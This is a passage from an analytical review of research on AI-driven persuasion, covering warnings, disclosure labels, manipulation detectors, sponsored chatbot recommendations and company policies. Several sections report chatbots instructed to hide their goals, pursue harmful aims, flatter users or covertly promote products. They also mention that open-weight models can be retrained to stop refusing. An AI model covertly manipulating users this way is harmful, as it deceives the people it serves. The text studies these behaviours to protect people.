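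*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling people that an ad is targeted at them makes the targeting less effective. The researchers chose people who scored high or low on openness to experience and showed them real British political ads from Facebook. Each person saw five ads that did not match their level of openness and ten that did. On half of the matching ads, a pop-up warned that the text seemed tailored to appeal to the reader. The table shows how persuasive people found the ads, on a scale from 1 to 5.

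| Study | Participants | Non-matching ads | Matching ads with warning | Matching ads without warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| 2a | 432 | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| 2b | 669 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

The matching ads kept most of their advantage despite the warning. Combining the three studies suggests that the warning removed roughly a quarter of it. Carrella and colleagues' conclusion that the warning made no practical difference is a little too strong, because they treated any change smaller than 0.126 points as negligible when the whole advantage was only about 0.15 to 0.22 points. A warning could have removed more than half of the advantage and still counted as negligible.

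These are ratings of the ads, so they don't show whether anyone's political opinions changed. The researchers acknowledge that some people may even have taken the pop-up as a sign that the ad would suit them.

### Saying that it is AI, or saying what it wants

A label that says only that AI wrote a message seems to give almost no protection. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about policies moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label naming an AI or a human author believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's views moved. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes earlier studies in which people thought less of messages with an AI label, including vaccine messages written by GPT-3. Those studies mostly recorded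 what people thought of the messages, which may explain the difference.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared a label with a fuller disclosure. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot had the same instructions each time, and only the notice people saw differed.

| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's side, in points out of 100 |
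|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| Prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, even without a label. The fuller notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal. People who saw it argued back more and thought less of the campaign behind the chatbot. The experiment did not test each part of the notice separately, so they may have reacted mainly to the secrecy. The EU's AI Act requires a notice like the label that made no difference in this experiment.

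A general warning can help protect people even when a campaign hides the instructions it gave its model, as a campaign that breaks the rules would. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5 argued about politics with 3,208 Americans, usually against their own view. Before the conversation, some people read a short warning that users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side. Warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, also telling people which side the model would take gave no detectable extra protection.

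Schools or chatbot companies could give everyone such a warning without having to detect manipulators. The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. But it might undermine a health worker's honest chatbot as much as a propagandist's, since neither experiment tested whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also expect that disclosures may lose their effect as people get used to them.

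### Warnings in the middle of a conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested much more detailed warnings. Their 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering people with money questions towards risky decisions. After the third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface marked suspicious replies and explained the tactic and the aim behind them. The beliefs of people who saw these warnings moved 78% less in the chatbot's direction.

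However, the researchers had the chatbot record its tactic and aim before each reply, so the interface did not have to detect them. A real tool would have to infer them from the text. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, their agreement was only moderate (0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A language model's agreement with them was close to chance (0.01 to 0.11). The 78% is therefore evidence of what warnings might achieve if a tool could reliably identify tactics and aims. We also don't know how much the detailed explanations added, because nobody in the experiment received only the general notice.

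*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with a working detector. In it, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them, favoured a brand or pretended to have human feelings. Immediate warnings reduced how often people followed its slanted recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to each warning, the figure was 63.0%, which was not significantly lower than with no warning. Teaching people about the tactics beforehand had no significant effect, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

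The warnings that worked did not make people better at spotting manipulation. Across the whole experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply. Someone who judged safeguards only by whether they improve detection would have rejected these warnings and might have adopted the personality test without knowing whether it protects anyone.

Research on "inoculation", which exposes people to weakened examples of manipulation in advance, has had similar results. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation improved people's judgment of information without making them distrust everything. But in five other studies, with 7,286 people, training against emotional manipulation helped people recognise the technique, but helped them tell true information from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most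 of this research used posts and articles, so the findings may not apply to conversations.

### Sponsored recommendations

Warnings had less effect on people's choices in an online bookshop. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 Americans choose an eBook from a real catalogue. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

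| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels roughly doubled detection, but the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 percentage points. That fall was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 12-point fall to a 1-point rise. People may have had less reason to resist than in a political argument, because they had no opinion to defend and a sponsored book can still be a good one.

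The "Sponsored" labels also did not reveal that the chatbots undersold rival books. Adding caveats to those books, or describing them flatly, predicted people's choices better than praising the sponsored ones did. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user's short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table may help because it makes the model describe every option in the same way. Asking for the best case on each side of a political question might help in a similar way, but that would need to be tested separately.

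In the bookshop experiment, covert promotion nearly doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, and few of them could identify the promotion. By contrast, a chatbot that covertly argued about basic income for eight weeks had little effect. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have a meaningful influence, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate. That may hold for political opinions, but the bookshop result suggests that it doesn't hold for shopping.

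### What AI companies prohibit

AI companies set limits on persuasion in two kinds of document. Usage policies set out what customers may not do with a model. Safety frameworks list which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Companies revise both often, so the table gives dates.

| Company | Usage policy | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and profiling people to infer sensitive traits (October 2025) | Tracked persuasion from 2023 and dropped it in April 2025 |
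| Anthropic | Allows ordinary political content but bans voter targeting and deceptive election content (September 2025) | No threshold for persuasion in the 2024 version, which called the ability too poorly understood |
| Google DeepMind | Google bans impersonation and misleading claims about elections, but not political persuasion as such (December 2024) | Added "harmful manipulation" in September 2025 |

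In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion, the model's highest rating in any category. When OpenAI later dropped persuasion as a risk category, it said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and by investigating misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale.

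Neither thresholds nor usage policies are clearly safer. A firm that sends tailored messages to 5,000 voters would fall far below Google DeepMind's threshold, although it would break OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies. But a usage policy only helps if the company catches the customers who break it. The operations that Anthropic described in 2026 had used Claude to write messages or estimate people's politics before the company stopped them.

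### Whether models refuse

Models generally did what researchers asked in these experiments. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, a version of GPT-5.6 argued for policies after being told to hide its goal. In Smith and colleagues' study, a version of Gemini 3.1 pursued harmful aims while giving advice. All five models in the bookshop experiment promoted sponsored books, covertly when told to, with no significant differences between them. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier study in which most of 23 leading models, when gently nudged, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much.

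This evidence is indirect because the researchers were not trying to measure refusals, only to get working chatbots, and none of them asked a model to pick out vulnerable voters. A model might refuse that request and still write the messages. Arguing for a housing policy is an ordinary task, and a request for such text usually doesn't show whether it is for a public website or for people chosen by their inferred politics. A company that can review all of a customer's requests together is more likely to notice the targeting.

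Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer, where no company sees the requests, and train it further to stop it refusing. Two of the five models in the bookshop, from DeepSeek and Qwen, are open-weight. In the *Levers* study, extra training made a small open model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Company safeguards can therefore make targeting less convenient and expose careless operators, but they can't stop a capable group from using AI to persuade. Such a group still needs accounts, phone numbers or advertising space, so social media and telephone companies may be able to stop messages that an AI company never sees.

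### Looking at how a model persuades

El-Sayed and colleagues argue that AI companies have concentrated on outcome harms, which result from what someone comes to believe or do. They think companies should pay more attention to process harms, where manipulation damages a person's ability to decide for themselves, even if the decision turns out well. Outcomes are hard to judge in advance because they depend on the person. A chatbot that persuades people to count calories might help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. But a company can look for threats or false claims of expertise without knowing who will read them.

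The researchers list six mechanisms and rank them by their risk of process harm:

| Risk | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Higher | Deception and lack of transparency; manipulative strategies such as threats and fearmongering |
| Intermediate | Seeming human; building trust and rapport; altering how choices are presented |
| Lower | Personalisation |

Personalisation ranks lowest because giving people reasons that matter to them can respect their judgment. Someone in a hurry may want to know that the train is faster, while someone worried about the climate may care more about its emissions. But personalisation can be dangerous when it strengthens the other mechanisms, for example by directing a frightening message to someone prone to anxiety.

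El-Sayed and colleagues suggest reducing the risk by testing models on people, trying to provoke manipulation, instructing models to avoid it and training classifiers to detect it. They acknowledge that instructions are fragile and that a determined person can get round simple classifiers. Smith and colleagues tried and failed to build a classifier, which suggests that detection was still hard in 2026.

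Even a good classifier would not find the conversations with the most influence, because the tactics it detects are a poor guide to how far beliefs move. Detecting them is still useful, since manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails, but a company would need to measure influence separately. Shen and colleagues propose "belief impact auditing", which would check how models affect people's beliefs. An audit would need a comparison group, like any measurement of a treatment effect. It would also flag a model that changes minds with good evidence, so someone would still have to judge how the model changed them.

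### Restricting the data and the predictors

Platforms and researchers can also make people's opinions harder to predict. Reddit and X started charging for most large-scale access to posts in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. Limits on bulk access probably make individuals harder to profile, since GPT-4o guessed Reddit users' party more accurately from several of their texts than from one.

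These limits affect honest researchers most, because a covert operation can ignore a platform's terms or buy data from someone who has broken them. Several of the studies that showed what models can infer used Reddit posts. If only platforms and rule-breakers have the data, the public will find it harder to learn how accurate profiling has become. Giving approved researchers secure access would reduce this problem, though it takes time and favours people at well-funded universities.

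Data minimisation means collecting only what a service needs and deleting it afterwards. A chatbot company could remember that the mother likes short answers without storing a summary of her views on medicine. A thief, a new owner or a future advertising department would then have no summary to misuse. But the chatbot would be less helpful, since it might forget a worry that she would like it to remember.

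Researchers who build opinion predictors can release them in stages, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, publishing larger versions over nine months while watching for misuse. This would now achieve little for the Debate.org map, because Lee and colleagues have already published it and general-purpose models can make similar guesses. Staged release makes more sense for a predictor that identifies individuals' views much better than anything already available.

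Data from persuasion experiments may need more care than belief maps do, because detailed records from many experiments could help someone train a model to predict who responds to which message. But other researchers need those records to check results, and two of the best-known experiments on AI persuasion needed corrections in September 2026. One compromise is to publish the code and group averages, and let approved researchers analyse individual records on a secure server.

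### Using predictors to protect people

Some researchers want to use the same kind of predictor for defence. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* suggests a browser extension that would learn a user's personality and warn them about political ads that seem tailored to it. Carrella and colleagues tested roughly this kind of warning, with disappointing results. The extension would also hold the profile a persuader would want, so it would be safest on the user's own computer. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose an open-weight model for their detector partly so that it could run there, so open weights can help with defence too.

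A health agency could use a belief map to find groups that have probably come across a false claim about vaccines, and choose a correction that addresses their concerns. Two studies suggest that adapting the message could help. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) is about replies to harmful posts, and *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports that personalised models can help groups form more accurate beliefs.

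But this is also targeting. The agency would be guessing parents' beliefs without asking them, and some people would object to that whoever did it. Many of the guesses would also be wrong. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 parents have seen a false claim, and a predictor is right about 80% of those who have and 80% of those who haven't. It would flag 4,000 parents who had seen the claim and 19,000 who had not. If the agency wrote to all 23,000 about the claim, it would be introducing it to more than four in five of them.

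The agency could avoid most of this by addressing groups, which belief maps describe better than they describe individuals. If the claim is spreading in certain towns or online forums, the agency could post a correction there for anyone to read and dispute, without needing a list of individuals. It would still be deciding which claims are false, and health agencies sometimes get that wrong. It could publish its evidence and its reasons for choosing those places so that parents who disagree can challenge them.
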